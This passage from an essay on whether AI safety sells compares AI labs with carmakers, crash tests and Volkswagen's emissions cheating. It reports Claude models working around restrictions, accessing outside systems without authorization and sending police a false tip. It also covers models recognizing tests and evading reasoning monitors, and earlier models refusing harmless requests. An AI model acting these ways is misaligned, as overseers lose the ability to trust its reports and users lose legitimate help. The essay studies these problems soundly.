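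Demand for safety should therefore be strongest in businesses with a lot to lose. The most specific public evidence is consistent with this. Nick Johnston, who runs technology partnerships at the software company Salesforce, told Kahn that Salesforce's customers had pushed it towards a closer relationship with Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure than its competitors. The pressure came especially from customers in finance and health care, where a leak can bring fines and lawsuits as well as embarrassment. The account is second-hand, though, and Salesforce is both a business partner of Anthropic and an investor in it.

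Anthropic's market share is less informative, because it doesn't show why customers chose the company. Kahn cites a survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that put Anthropic's share of the business market at about a third, OpenAI's at 25% and Google's at about 20%. OpenAI disputed the figures and pointed out that it had more than a million business customers. But figures that Anthropic and OpenAI gave investors in 2025 showed Anthropic slightly ahead in sales to firms building on their models, with $3.1 billion to OpenAI's $2.9 billion.

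Kahn himself thinks they came largely because Claude was better at the work, particularly programming. The design company Figma, which had built many of its early AI features on OpenAI's models, chose Claude for a tool that turns written instructions into working apps because Claude's code was "consistently impressive". It kept using OpenAI and Google for other features. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, switched some Office features to Claude after finding it better at spreadsheets and presentations. Nobody at either company seems to have mentioned safety. Distribution also mattered, because Amazon had built Claude into the cloud service that many businesses already used. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers.

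Quality and safety overlap, however, because the product safety that Anthropic sells includes reliability, such as code that works the first time. Kahn found that most businesses would pay more for even a slight gain in accuracy on essential tasks, and that Claude cost considerably more than its rivals. If reliability counts as safety, this could be called a premium for safety, but the claim that safety sells then comes close to the claim that good products sell, which Detroit's carmakers would have accepted.

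A better test is what happens when a lab's quality slips but its reputation for safety stays about the same. Something like this may have happened in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% in three months, slow by its standards. Mowshowitz attributes much of the slowdown to a temporary drop in Claude's quality relative to its rivals. He writes that users disliked several new versions of Claude Opus, while OpenAI's Astra model was impressive. On this reading, customers were buying performance, and the safety brand did not keep them when performance disappointed.

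The test is not clean, because Mowshowitz also mentions problems over data retention and a possible seasonal dip. Anthropic's reputation for safety was also under strain. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) recounts that by early September the company had disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems in July, so a cautious customer had no obviously safer lab to turn to.

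Anthropic tells prospective shareholders, in the filing for its share sale, that its focus on safety may attract businesses, and that a perceived lapse could therefore do it disproportionate damage. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlights a related warning that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves against lawsuits, so the passages are weak evidence of what customers want. But the reasoning about lapses is sound, because customers who chose Claude for its safety would lose their reason for choosing it if it turned out to be unsafe, while those who chose it for the code it writes would not.

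### Safeguards that customers dislike

Ford's seat belts were uncomfortable and stained people's clothes. An AI model's safeguards can also annoy the people they are supposed to reassure, mostly by making the model refuse harmless requests. Users of Claude 2.1, a model from late 2023, complained that it would not explain how to "kill" a process, the ordinary programming term for stopping a program. When Anthropic introduced Claude 3 in March 2024, it acknowledged that earlier Claude models had often refused unnecessarily, and advertised the new ones as less likely to do so.

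In early 2025 Anthropic tested its screening classifiers against prompts designed to get round Claude's safeguards. The classifiers cut the success rate of these prompts from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by about 24%. At that rate, a business that sends Claude a million ordinary requests a day would have 3,800 more of them refused.

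Whether such a business wants the classifiers depends on what they stop. If they keep a stranger from extracting its clients' records, the business may well accept the refusals. But these classifiers were mainly meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and for those harms *L* is close to zero for the business. Customer pressure to reduce refusals is healthy up to a point, since many refusals protected no one, but beyond that point customers are asking for less safety.

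Individual users have shown even less sign of choosing a model for its safety. When Anthropic filed a draft IPO registration in June 2026, Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott said Claude had a solid base of business users but was "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform", according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Anthropic had by then spent months promoting Claude as the assistant without ads, but ChatGPT was free, familiar and already on people's phones.

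### Recruits and investors

A reputation for safety may help an AI lab more in hiring than in sales. Few people can train a leading AI model, many of them worry about where the technology is going, and they can usually choose their employer. If some would rather work for a careful lab, that lab can recruit people its rivals could not get at the same salary.

One of these recruits, Jacob Coxon, joined Anthropic from OpenAI in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for making its models safe, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima. He specialized in training new models on vast amounts of text, which makes them more capable, rather than in safety research. Anthropic's reputation for caution had therefore helped it build more powerful AI. That fits its bet on keeping careful labs at the frontier, but it won't reassure someone who thinks the race itself is the danger.

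Coxon resigned in September 2026, after four months, and warned that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His announcement drew more than 115 million views. Gonzales reports that he told WIRED Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, and that he did not believe it was cutting corners. But he thought no company could safely build AI that outperforms people at most tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down.

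Coxon also gave up money by leaving. Anthropic's employees must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and he told Axios that he left two months short of that. The company was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion, so the shares could have been worth a great deal. Outsiders could infer little about his priorities from his move from OpenAI to Anthropic, since the new job was probably well paid too, but they could infer much more from his decision to leave. He kept his shares in OpenAI, but his warning was about the whole industry, including OpenAI, and it is hard to see how he could have expected the warning to raise their value.

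A safety brand attracts employees who are unusually likely to leave, and to say why in public, if they decide the work is too dangerous. An Anthropic safety researcher left earlier in the year to study poetry, warning that "the world is in peril".

One case cannot show how much a reputation for safety helps overall. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks people's careers, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. But Anthropic was also the younger company, and its fast-rising shares may also have drawn engineers. Better evidence would be engineers who accepted less money to work there. Economists look for this kind of pay cut to learn what workers will give up for a pleasant or worthy job, but it is hard to find at a company that can afford to pay as much as anyone.

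Investors are easier to divide into those who wanted safety for its own sake and those who wanted a return. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on catastrophic risks, led Anthropic's first large investment round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Anthropic had no product then and, as Dario Amodei admits, no idea how it would make money. Investors like Tallinn had a positive *v*, in the terms used earlier, and for a while the company's reputation for safety was much of what it could offer them.

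Later investors had more ordinary motives. Amazon, which committed $8 billion, also wanted Claude for its cloud customers. Anthropic has still emphasized responsible development when courting investors, as To Vima notes. Under the terms in its filing, shareholders will also give up an unusual amount of control. The founders' company will hold 50.1% of most shareholder votes, and a trust with no financial stake will be able to elect a majority of the board. Investors who accept this might be paying for safety, but Anthropic's growth would be reason enough to accept it. Investors also accepted founder control at Google and Meta, where the attraction was growth.

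### Reminding people of the danger

GM objected to Ford's campaign for a different reason. It thought talk of crashes spoiled the pleasure of driving and would hurt every carmaker. Ronan repeats Nader's account that GM executives privately pressed their former colleagues at Ford to end the campaign. According to Gioino, airlines came to share GM's view. They have since turned even the compulsory safety briefing into short comic films and songs.

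The objection fails to separate the effect of safety advertising on the industry from its effect on the firm that advertises. Suppose a small firm has 20 of a market's 100 customers and its larger rivals have 80. The small firm's warnings frighten five people out of the market, one of its own customers and four of its rivals'. They also persuade three of the rivals' customers to switch. The small firm now has 22 customers and the rivals have 73. GM had half the American car market, so it had good reason to dislike a campaign that might have benefited Ford. GM's complaint was about total sales, so Ford's steady market share does not refute it. Total sales did fall in 1956, but they had been exceptionally high the year before, and there is no sign that Ford's advertisements caused the fall.

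Anthropic ran a television advertisement called "There's hope in hard questions". It opened on a burning house, then showed a crowd under facial recognition, a person sleeping in the street and rows of tombstones, while a voice asked questions such as "Can AI be trusted?" Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's largest rival, wrote that he had thought it was satire. He is not a neutral critic, but it is easy to see why he thought so. Gioino worries that ordinary viewers will remember the tombstones and forget which company was promising to prevent those deaths.

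Amodei has replied to the general charge, though not to the ridicule of this advertisement. Besides blaming undelivered benefits for the public's distrust, he pointed out in a long post on X that he had written one major essay on AI's risks and one on its benefits. The essays don't justify the advertisement, because far more people see a television commercial than read a long essay, and this commercial put the dangers first.

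The airline comparison also fits some customers better than others. Nervous passengers would rather not think about crashes, but a bank employs people to think about what could go wrong, and they will ask about leaks and errors whether or not Anthropic mentions them. For a company that earns most of its money from businesses, advertising danger to the general public is therefore a strange use of a television budget, unless the ads are also meant for recruits and legislators.

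### Safety when other things are not equal

The older cases suggest that safety can win customers, but usually only when they don't have to give up much else for it. Ford's buyers accepted the stronger door latches that came with the car but mostly refused the optional belts. The mall shoppers kept their privacy if they already had it but rarely paid $2 to get it. Volvo did well with the minority of buyers who wanted more safety than that. If AI buyers behave the same way, a safety reputation should help a lab most when its models are about as good as its rivals', and with customers who would suffer most from a failure.

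The Salesforce account supports the second half of that prediction. The first half has been tested less, because Anthropic also had the best model for programming for much of the time it was winning business customers, and its growth slowed when its models fell behind. The most persuasive evidence for the safety brand would be banks or hospitals staying with Claude while a rival's model was clearly better and cheaper. Figma and Microsoft, which chose models task by task, are more like the car buyers who preferred Chevrolet's new styling.

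When Anthropic was small, it could have relied, as Volvo does, on the customers who cared most about safety. At nearly $17 billion a quarter, it is now closer to Ford's position and needs a large part of the whole market, including many businesses for which *r* × *L* is small.

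## How buyers can check a safety claim

The bank in the earlier example would pay up to $500,000 more a year for a model that cut its annual risk of a leak from 2% to 1%. But it first has to find out which model is safer, and it won't learn that from its own experience. The chance of going ten years without a leak is 82% with the riskier model and 90% with the safer one, so a decade without a leak is almost no evidence either way.

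Economists call a product a credence good when buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973. Repairs are the standard example, because a driver whose mechanic replaces a part seldom knows whether the old one was faulty. Crash protection is similar, because most owners never have a serious crash, and someone who survives one cannot know how well a different car would have protected them.

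When buyers can't check a safety claim, honest sellers suffer too. Suppose a safer car costs $1,000 more to build, and buyers would pay $1,500 more if they could be sure of getting one. Every carmaker says its cars are safe, but only half are telling the truth. A buyer who can't tell which half should pay only $750 extra for a car advertised as safe. The honest makers lose $250 on each car, and as they stop making safer cars, the claim becomes worth even less. George Akerlof described this process in 1970, using the market for used cars. An outside test can stop it, because buyers who trust the test can pay the honest makers the full $1,500.

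A restaurant doesn't need an inspector to prove that its food tastes good, because customers who dislike it stop coming. But a carmaker that skimped on crash protection might keep its customers and reputation for decades.

### What a crash test measures

In 1979 the US government began crash-testing new cars and publishing the results for buyers. Its road safety agency drove each car straight into a solid wall at 35 miles an hour, 5 more than the law required the car to withstand. Each front seat held a belted dummy with instruments in its head, chest and thighs.

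The agency scored the blow to the head with a formula called the Head Injury Criterion:

HIC = *T* × *a*^2.5

Here *a* is the head's average acceleration, in multiples of gravity, over *T* seconds, and the testers use whichever part of the crash gives the highest score. An average of 60 times gravity for 15 thousandths of a second scores about 420, and 80 times gravity for the same period scores about 860, so a blow one third harder scores about twice as high. US regulations now allow a maximum of 700 for a dummy the size of an average man.

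From the 1994 model year the agency gave star ratings. It first used earlier injury research to convert the head and chest measurements into probabilities of serious injury, and then combined them:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *P*head) × (1 − *P*chest)

If a car had an 8% chance of causing a serious head injury and a 5% chance of causing a serious chest injury, the combined chance was 12.6%. That car would have earned four stars, which covered 11% to 20%, while five stars required 10% or below. The agency has since changed the formula and added other kinds of crash.

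A flat wall spreads the force across the whole front of the car, but in many real crashes only part of the front hits something. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, began testing for this in 1995 by driving cars into a crushable barrier at 40 miles an hour so that 40% of the front hit it. Euro NCAP, a European programme backed by governments and motoring groups, published its first results from a similar test in 1997. That July, Volvo's S40 earned four stars, a rating carmakers had complained no car could achieve under Euro NCAP's rules.

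IIHS rates cars good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Its engineers look at how well the driver's space keeps its shape, how the crash-test dummy moves, and what the instruments record. The Acura TL, for example, was rated good. Autobytel quotes the engineers' findings that the driver's space held up "reasonably well", the dummy's movement was well controlled, and the risk of significant injury was low.

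IIHS buys its test cars from dealers, so a carmaker cannot refuse to take part. The insurers that fund it pay for many crash injuries, so they have little reason to want a dangerous car rated well.

### The small-overlap test of 2012

By 2012 nearly every new car earned a good rating in the 40% test, so the result no longer helped buyers choose. But people were still dying in frontal crashes. According to Insurance Journal's *Luxury Cars Lag in Frontal Crash Safety* (2012), nearly a quarter of the frontal crashes that seriously injured or killed someone in the front seats were small-overlap crashes, in which only the outer edge of the car's front hits a tree, a pole or another car. The obstacle can miss the beams that absorb most of the energy, which lie further in, and push the front wheel back towards the driver's feet.

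IIHS recreated this by crashing cars into a rigid, five-foot-tall barrier at 40 miles an hour, with only the driver's-side quarter of the front hitting it. It started with 11 midsize luxury and near-luxury cars. Its president, Adrian Lund, explained that such models usually get advanced safety features first.

Most of these expensive cars did badly. Claims Journal (2012) reported that only the Acura TL and Volvo S60 were rated good, and the Infiniti G acceptable. The BMW 3 Series, Acura TSX, Lincoln MKZ and Volkswagen CC were rated marginal, and the Mercedes C-Class, Audi A4 and two Lexus models poor. The Volvo had the best structure, with the barrier pushing only a few inches into the driver's space.

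A good result on a new test is much stronger evidence than a good result on an old one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a maker who designs for real crashes has a 60% chance of passing a new test, and one who only advertises safety has a 15% chance. A buyer who starts out thinking Volvo is equally likely to be either kind should think it 80% likely to be the first kind if it passes. If both kinds have learned to pass an old test, with chances of 98% and 95%, a pass should raise the buyer's estimate only from 50% to 51%.

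IIHS had published research on small-overlap crashes in 2009, so the carmakers had some warning, but most of the 11 models were already on sale by then. Volvo had run similar tests since the late 1980s, according to Automotive Fleet, and had used the results to design new models. For more than twenty years, it spent money on protection that no rating agency credited. Volvo may have expected an eventual commercial benefit, but that spending is better evidence of its priorities than any of its advertisements.

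The test gave less support to judging cars by brand in general. Acura had no comparable reputation for safety, but its TL did as well as Volvo's S60, while another Acura model was only marginal. A buyer who relied on brand reputation would have missed the TL.

Volvo issued a press release the same day, *Volvo S60 Earns Top Rating of "Good" in IIHS' New Crash Test* (2012), listing the rivals its car had beaten. Two to three weeks later, IIHS interviewed managers at 206 of Volvo's 314 US dealerships, and 49% had noticed more customers getting in touch (Cicchino, 2012, *Survey of Volvo dealers about effects of small overlap frontal crash test*). The survey recorded managers' impressions rather than sales, but it suggests that outside proof helped even a brand that had stood for safety for decades.

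Once carmakers know a test well, they can design cars to do well on it rather than to protect people in real crashes. In 2016 IIHS took seven small SUVs with good small-overlap ratings and hit them on the passenger's side, which it had never tested. Only the Hyundai Tucson did well enough for a good rating. Some manufacturers had strengthened only the side that IIHS had been hitting.

### Deaths on the road

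Fatality records avoid this problem because a carmaker can't design a car to do well only in the crashes that are recorded. For models from around 2011, IIHS found an average of 28 driver deaths a year for every million registered cars. The rate was 149 for the Kia Rio, a cheap small car, and zero for the four-wheel-drive Volvo XC90.

Eight other models, including a Honda minivan and a Subaru saloon, also had no deaths, and a zero can be partly luck. IIHS included models with as few as 100,000 vehicle years. At the average death rate, a model with that few would have 2.8 expected deaths but still about a 6% chance of recording none. Among more than a hundred models, several could record none by chance.

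The drivers are a bigger problem. A model's death rate is

deaths per car = crashes per car × deaths per crash,

and a crash test measures only how well the car protects people once it has crashed. If careful people buy Volvos and crash half as often as other drivers, Volvos will have half the death rate even if they protect people no better than other cars do. IIHS adjusts its figures for drivers' age and sex, among other things, but it cannot adjust for caution. Volvo's own advertising makes this worse, because someone who chooses a car for its safety probably also drives more slowly in the rain.

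Crash tests and death rates have different weaknesses, so a car model that does well on both, especially on an unfamiliar crash test, is very probably safer.

### A reinforced Volvo and a Volkswagen that recognized tests

In 1990 Volvo ran a commercial that faked a kind of crash test, in which a monster truck crushed every car in a row except a Volvo estate. The production crew had reinforced the Volvo with wood and steel and sawn through roof pillars on some of the other cars. After the Texas attorney general took action, Volvo withdrew the commercial, published corrections in newspapers and paid $316,250 to cover the state's costs, and its advertising agency gave up the account.

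Volvo said that the commercial recreated a real event in Vermont, where one of its cars had survived such a truck. It also said that the crew needed the car to last through repeated takes. Volvo's cars may well have had stronger roofs than most. But viewers could not tell the fake from a fair demonstration, and they learned of the fakery only because someone at the filming reported it.

Volkswagen went further and deceived a government test. American regulators measured exhaust fumes by running each car on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars monitored the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched a test, it turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide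 had the software.

Researchers from West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting measuring equipment in the back of the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They drove one, a diesel Passat, from Los Angeles to Seattle. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year and admitted the deception in September 2015 only after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next models.

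The researchers caught Volkswagen because the car's software could not detect that their drive was a test. More rigorous measurement on laboratory rollers would not have exposed the cheating.

### Apple's privacy labels and Private Cloud Compute

Privacy is also a credence good, since people rarely find out what a company did with their data. Since December 2020 Apple has required every new or updated app in its App Store to have a privacy label saying what data the app collects and why. The developer fills in the label, and Apple doesn't check it.

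*Longitudinal Analysis of Privacy Labels in the Apple App Store* (Balash, Ali and colleagues, 2023) tracked about 1.6 million apps for more than a year. Of the apps with labels, 41.8% had labels saying they collected no data. Such labels were more common when developers had to add a label to release an update (50%) than when they added one voluntarily (41%), which suggests that many developers picked the easiest answer. The researchers did not test the apps, but they cite Xiao and colleagues, who compared the labels of 5,102 apps with the data the apps sent and found that 67% of the apps did not disclose their practices accurately.

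Interviews with developers have shown that some inaccurate privacy labels were due to confusion. But developers also have an incentive to disclose too little, because other research found that people download fewer apps whose labels list sensitive data collection. An honest developer therefore loses customers to one with a false label.

When an iPhone's AI features need more computing power than the phone has, the phone can send the request to Private Cloud Compute, a system of Apple servers announced in 2024. Apple promises that these servers use a person's data only to answer the request and then delete it. It publishes the servers' software so that outside researchers can look for anything that would break the promise, and it keeps a public log of every version. Before sending a request, the phone checks that the server is running a version in the log. If Apple secretly installed software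 that kept copies of the data, without logging it, iPhones would refuse to use that server. Apple also offers up to $1 million to anyone who finds a serious flaw.

Buyers still have to trust Apple's chips to report correctly which software a server is running, and Apple has released readable source code for only part of the system. Even so, an expert can check far more of this promise than of an app's label, and ordinary customers benefit because Apple can't know which experts are looking.

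AI labs would find this hard to imitate for their models' behaviour. A programmer can read Apple's software and see whether it saves a file, but nobody can yet read the billions of numbers that make up Claude and tell how it will act in every situation.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Daniela Amodei compared publishing a model's flaws to a carmaker releasing its crash-test studies, but car buyers mostly rely on testers independent of the carmaker. The closest equivalent in AI is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Anyone can question Claude, but METR needs Anthropic's permission to see unreleased models, how Anthropic trains them, and what they do inside the company.

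In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. It expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about, and thinks it very unlikely that it has missed severe, pervasive misalignment. If it is wrong, it expects its monitoring and other safeguards to prevent much of the harm.

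In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They did not think the alignment training or the safeguards justified much confidence. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

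This is like calling a car safe because it can't go faster than 20 miles an hour. That may be true, but only until the maker fits a bigger engine.

The review was fairly light, and METR based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it. METR states that Anthropic cut nothing and that METR changed only minor wording and details of method in response to Anthropic's comments. Since the review was quite critical, Anthropic's power to veto it doesn't seem to have softened it much. In May, METR (2026) had also found that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of AI automating research.

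Anthropic then announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get much better access, similar to that of its own employees. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Outside evaluators would instead see the information and publish their conclusions.

The first results came in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers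 go faster. That is a reasonable worry, particularly for someone who thinks AI is already advancing too quickly, but the public must now take METR's conclusions largely on trust, which makes METR's judgement a credence good too.

People disagree about whether METR deserves that trust. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

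The objection about access is the most serious, because IIHS doesn't have this problem. If a carmaker dislikes a result, IIHS can still buy next year's model from a dealer. The social ties are less worrying so far, given how critical METR's reviews have been, though outsiders cannot know what METR might have written without those ties.

### Models that recognize tests

Some AI models show signs of recognizing when they are being tested. Researchers notice this partly because the reasoning that models write out before answering sometimes mentions that a situation looks artificial. In the system card, or safety document, released with GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, OpenAI reported more such signs than in earlier models. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations the possibility that the company's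 models recognize tests more often than it believes. In March, METR (2026) had warned that such recognition might weaken Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

If a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes a test, and recognizes a fraction *q* of them, then

misbehaviour in tests = (1 − *q*) × misbehaviour when it suspects nothing.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of tests. Its rate in ordinary use is also 0.1% if it recognizes none of the tests, but 1% if it recognizes 90% of them and behaves well in those. Testers don't know what share it recognizes, because a model may recognize a test without writing that it has.

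This closely resembles the Volkswagen case, except that Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to deceive, and nobody has shown that an AI lab did anything similar. A model can learn to spot tests from its training, which may include a lot of text about AI evaluations. Training may also reward it for behaving well on tests in particular. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that it is hard to tell whether a lab's training has just taught its models to game the published measures of alignment.

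Researchers are looking for an AI equivalent of the drive to Seattle, a way to see how a model behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested. In 2025 Anthropic identified patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent being tested, and suppressed them. Claude then misbehaved more often in some of the tests, which suggests that the ordinary results had made it look somewhat better behaved than it was. The method is promising, but it works only if researchers have found the right patterns, and only people with access to a model's internals can use it.

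### What models have done outside tests

Real incidents are the AI counterpart of deaths on the road. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police marked it as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

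Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing this, since most of it would probably never have come out otherwise. But no public authority counts these incidents the way governments count road deaths, so a lab that searches its records carefully and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that doesn't search. Comparing labs by the number of incidents they disclose would be a mistake, and would discourage them from disclosing any.

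Companies also choose how to describe what they disclose. Anthropic told Congress that earlier incidents in which Claude had hacked into outsiders' systems were best seen as the result of a "misconfiguration", not misaligned goals. It later retreated from this, according to a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Dario Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

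Sometimes even the lab doesn't know that a safeguard has failed. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in its August report an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in the classifiers meant to stop people from getting help with known chemical and biological weapons. Customers paying for Claude during that time had no reason to notice either, because the gap didn't affect their invoices or code.

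### Ratings of AI labs

The best-known outside rating is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. Seven experts graded nine companies for the summer 2026 edition. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that Anthropic came first overall and led in five of the six categories. The panel also criticized Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a missile strike on a girls' school in Iran. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he did not know how the military had used the company's system.

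The index is useful for comparing what labs promise, publish and do. But the experts mostly judge companies' policies, governance and openness, which is closer to grading a carmaker on its safety department than to crash-testing its cars. A lab with excellent documents could still train a dangerous model.

A top ranking is also weak evidence that a lab is safe enough. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reported both that Anthropic had scored highest and that the industry was failing to deal with existential threats. A buyer can use the ranking to find the most careful of nine labs, but needs the grades to judge whether any of them is careful enough.

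METR has tried something closer to a common test. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the risk that they might start operating outside their developers' control. All four companies took part voluntarily, and METR called the exercise a pilot. If it became regular and labs could not decline, it would begin to resemble IIHS's testing.

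### What a bank can check for itself

A bank can learn a good deal about product safety without anyone's help. It can take thousands of its customers' past questions, remove the names, and give them to several models. Because these are real questions, a model has little chance of telling the test from ordinary work. If *n* independent trials produce no failure, the bank can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below

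3 / *n*.

If a model answers 3,000 test questions without inventing an interest rate, it probably makes that error less than once in 1,000 questions. That may be good enough for a small firm. A bank that gets a million questions a day could still see up to 1,000 errors a day, and would need about three million error-free trials to lower that limit to one error a day. Computers can run that many trials if they can also check the answers.

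Leaks are harder to test for, because a thief looks for the weakest point instead of asking typical questions. The bank can hire people to attack the system, but even if they all fail, the system may still be vulnerable. The bank also has to repeat its tests whenever the lab changes the model. With enough effort, though, it can find out roughly which model is more reliable and harder to trick, and use that to estimate *r* in its calculation.

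Outsiders can partly check a lab's precautions against misuse. Specialists can ask a public model for help with a pathogen and see whether it refuses. But buyers can't see whether the lab's classifiers are working for every user or how well the lab guards its model weights. For that information, they depend on the lab and whichever evaluators it gives access to.

Nobody can currently verify a claim that a highly capable model will not turn against its developers. Cotra writes that researchers have no settled method for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems would try to escape human control. Buyers such as banks, outside evaluators such as METR, and developers such as Anthropic all lack the necessary test.

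## Setting rules that burden rivals more

A promise binds only the company that makes it. When Apple promised not to build profiles of its customers, Meta could keep building profiles of its own users. But in April 2021, Apple imposed a privacy rule on every company with an iPhone app, and Meta had to follow it.

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained why such a rule can be profitable in a 1983 article, *Raising Rivals' Costs*. A company can gain by raising its competitors' costs, even if its own costs rise too. Cutting prices to ruin a competitor means losing money now and hoping to recover it later, whereas raising a competitor's costs can increase profits immediately, even if the competitor stays in business.

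Suppose a mechanized coal mine needs one hour of labour to produce a ton of coal, and an old-fashioned mine needs three. A union agreement that raises wages by $2 an hour across the industry adds $2 a ton to the mechanized mine's costs and $6 to the old-fashioned mine's. If the price of coal then rises by $5, the mechanized mine earns $3 more on every ton. In general, a company gains from a rule when

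Δ*p* > Δ*c*,

where Δ*c* is the increase in its own cost per unit and Δ*p* is the increase in the price at which it can still sell as much as before.

The mine's owners may sincerely think miners deserve higher wages. The condition doesn't depend on their motives, and miners who keep their jobs get the extra $2 an hour either way.

### How App Tracking Transparency works

Every iPhone has a random code, called the identifier for advertisers, that apps could read by default until 2021. Aridor, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating The Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms*, give the example of someone who sees an advertisement for Nike shoes on Facebook and then buys a pair in Nike's app. Nike's app sent Meta a record of the purchase along with the phone's code, and Meta matched the code to the person who had seen the advertisement. Nike learned that its advertising worked,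 and Meta learned what sort of person buys running shoes.

Under App Tracking Transparency (ATT), an app that wants the code must first show a prompt in Apple's wording, asking whether to let it "track your activity across other companies' apps and websites". If the user taps "Ask App Not to Track", the phone gives the app a row of zeros instead of the code. Apple's rules also forbid the app from identifying the phone in other ways, such as by combining its model, language and network. Aridor and colleagues cite press and industry reports that 80% to 85% of people who saw the prompt refused.

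Apple left advertisers a limited way to measure results. When someone installs an app after tapping an advertisement, Apple's SKAdNetwork software sends the advertising company a report that identifies the campaign but not the person. In 2021 it delayed the report by at least a day, and the app could send only a number from 0 to 63 to describe what the person did next. The software didn't cover purchases on websites. Meta filled some of the gaps with statistical estimates of how many sales its advertisements had produced.

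Apple defines tracking as linking data from an app with data from "other companies' apps, websites, or offline properties" for advertising, or sharing data with data brokers. If someone downloads a marathon training app, Apple can use that download to choose an advertisement in its App Store, and this does not count as tracking because Apple owns the store. It does count as tracking if Meta learns of the download from the training app and uses it to choose an advertisement on Instagram. Meta can still combine what people do on Instagram with what they do on Facebook, so the definition favours any company that owns many popular apps.

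*Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with a definition from the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web. That definition depends on whether a company collects data in one context and uses it in another. This seems closer to what most people mind. Someone who dislikes advertisements based on their reading habits probably doesn't care much whether one company or two tracked them.

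### What the rule cost Meta and its advertisers

Aridor and colleagues compared two types of Meta campaign run by the same advertisers. One targeted people likely to buy from the advertiser, which required data from outside Meta. The other targeted people likely to click on a link, which Meta could observe itself. After ATT took effect, the share of people who clicked on the purchase campaigns fell relative to the click campaigns by about half a percentage point, or 37%, from a base of 1.4%. Because the same companies ran both types at the same time, a general slump in online shopping could not easily explain the gap.

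They also followed online retailers' revenue from a year before ATT to 18 months after. Retailers that had relied more on visitors from Facebook and Instagram lost about 39% of their revenue relative to those that had relied on them less. Small retailers accounted for the whole fall, while large ones showed no significant change. In separate data on 222 shops, orders from new customers fell by 28.5% at the shops that spent most heavily on Meta, relative to the others, but repeat orders did not fall significantly. This makes sense because a shop can email its existing customers but needs advertising to find new ones.

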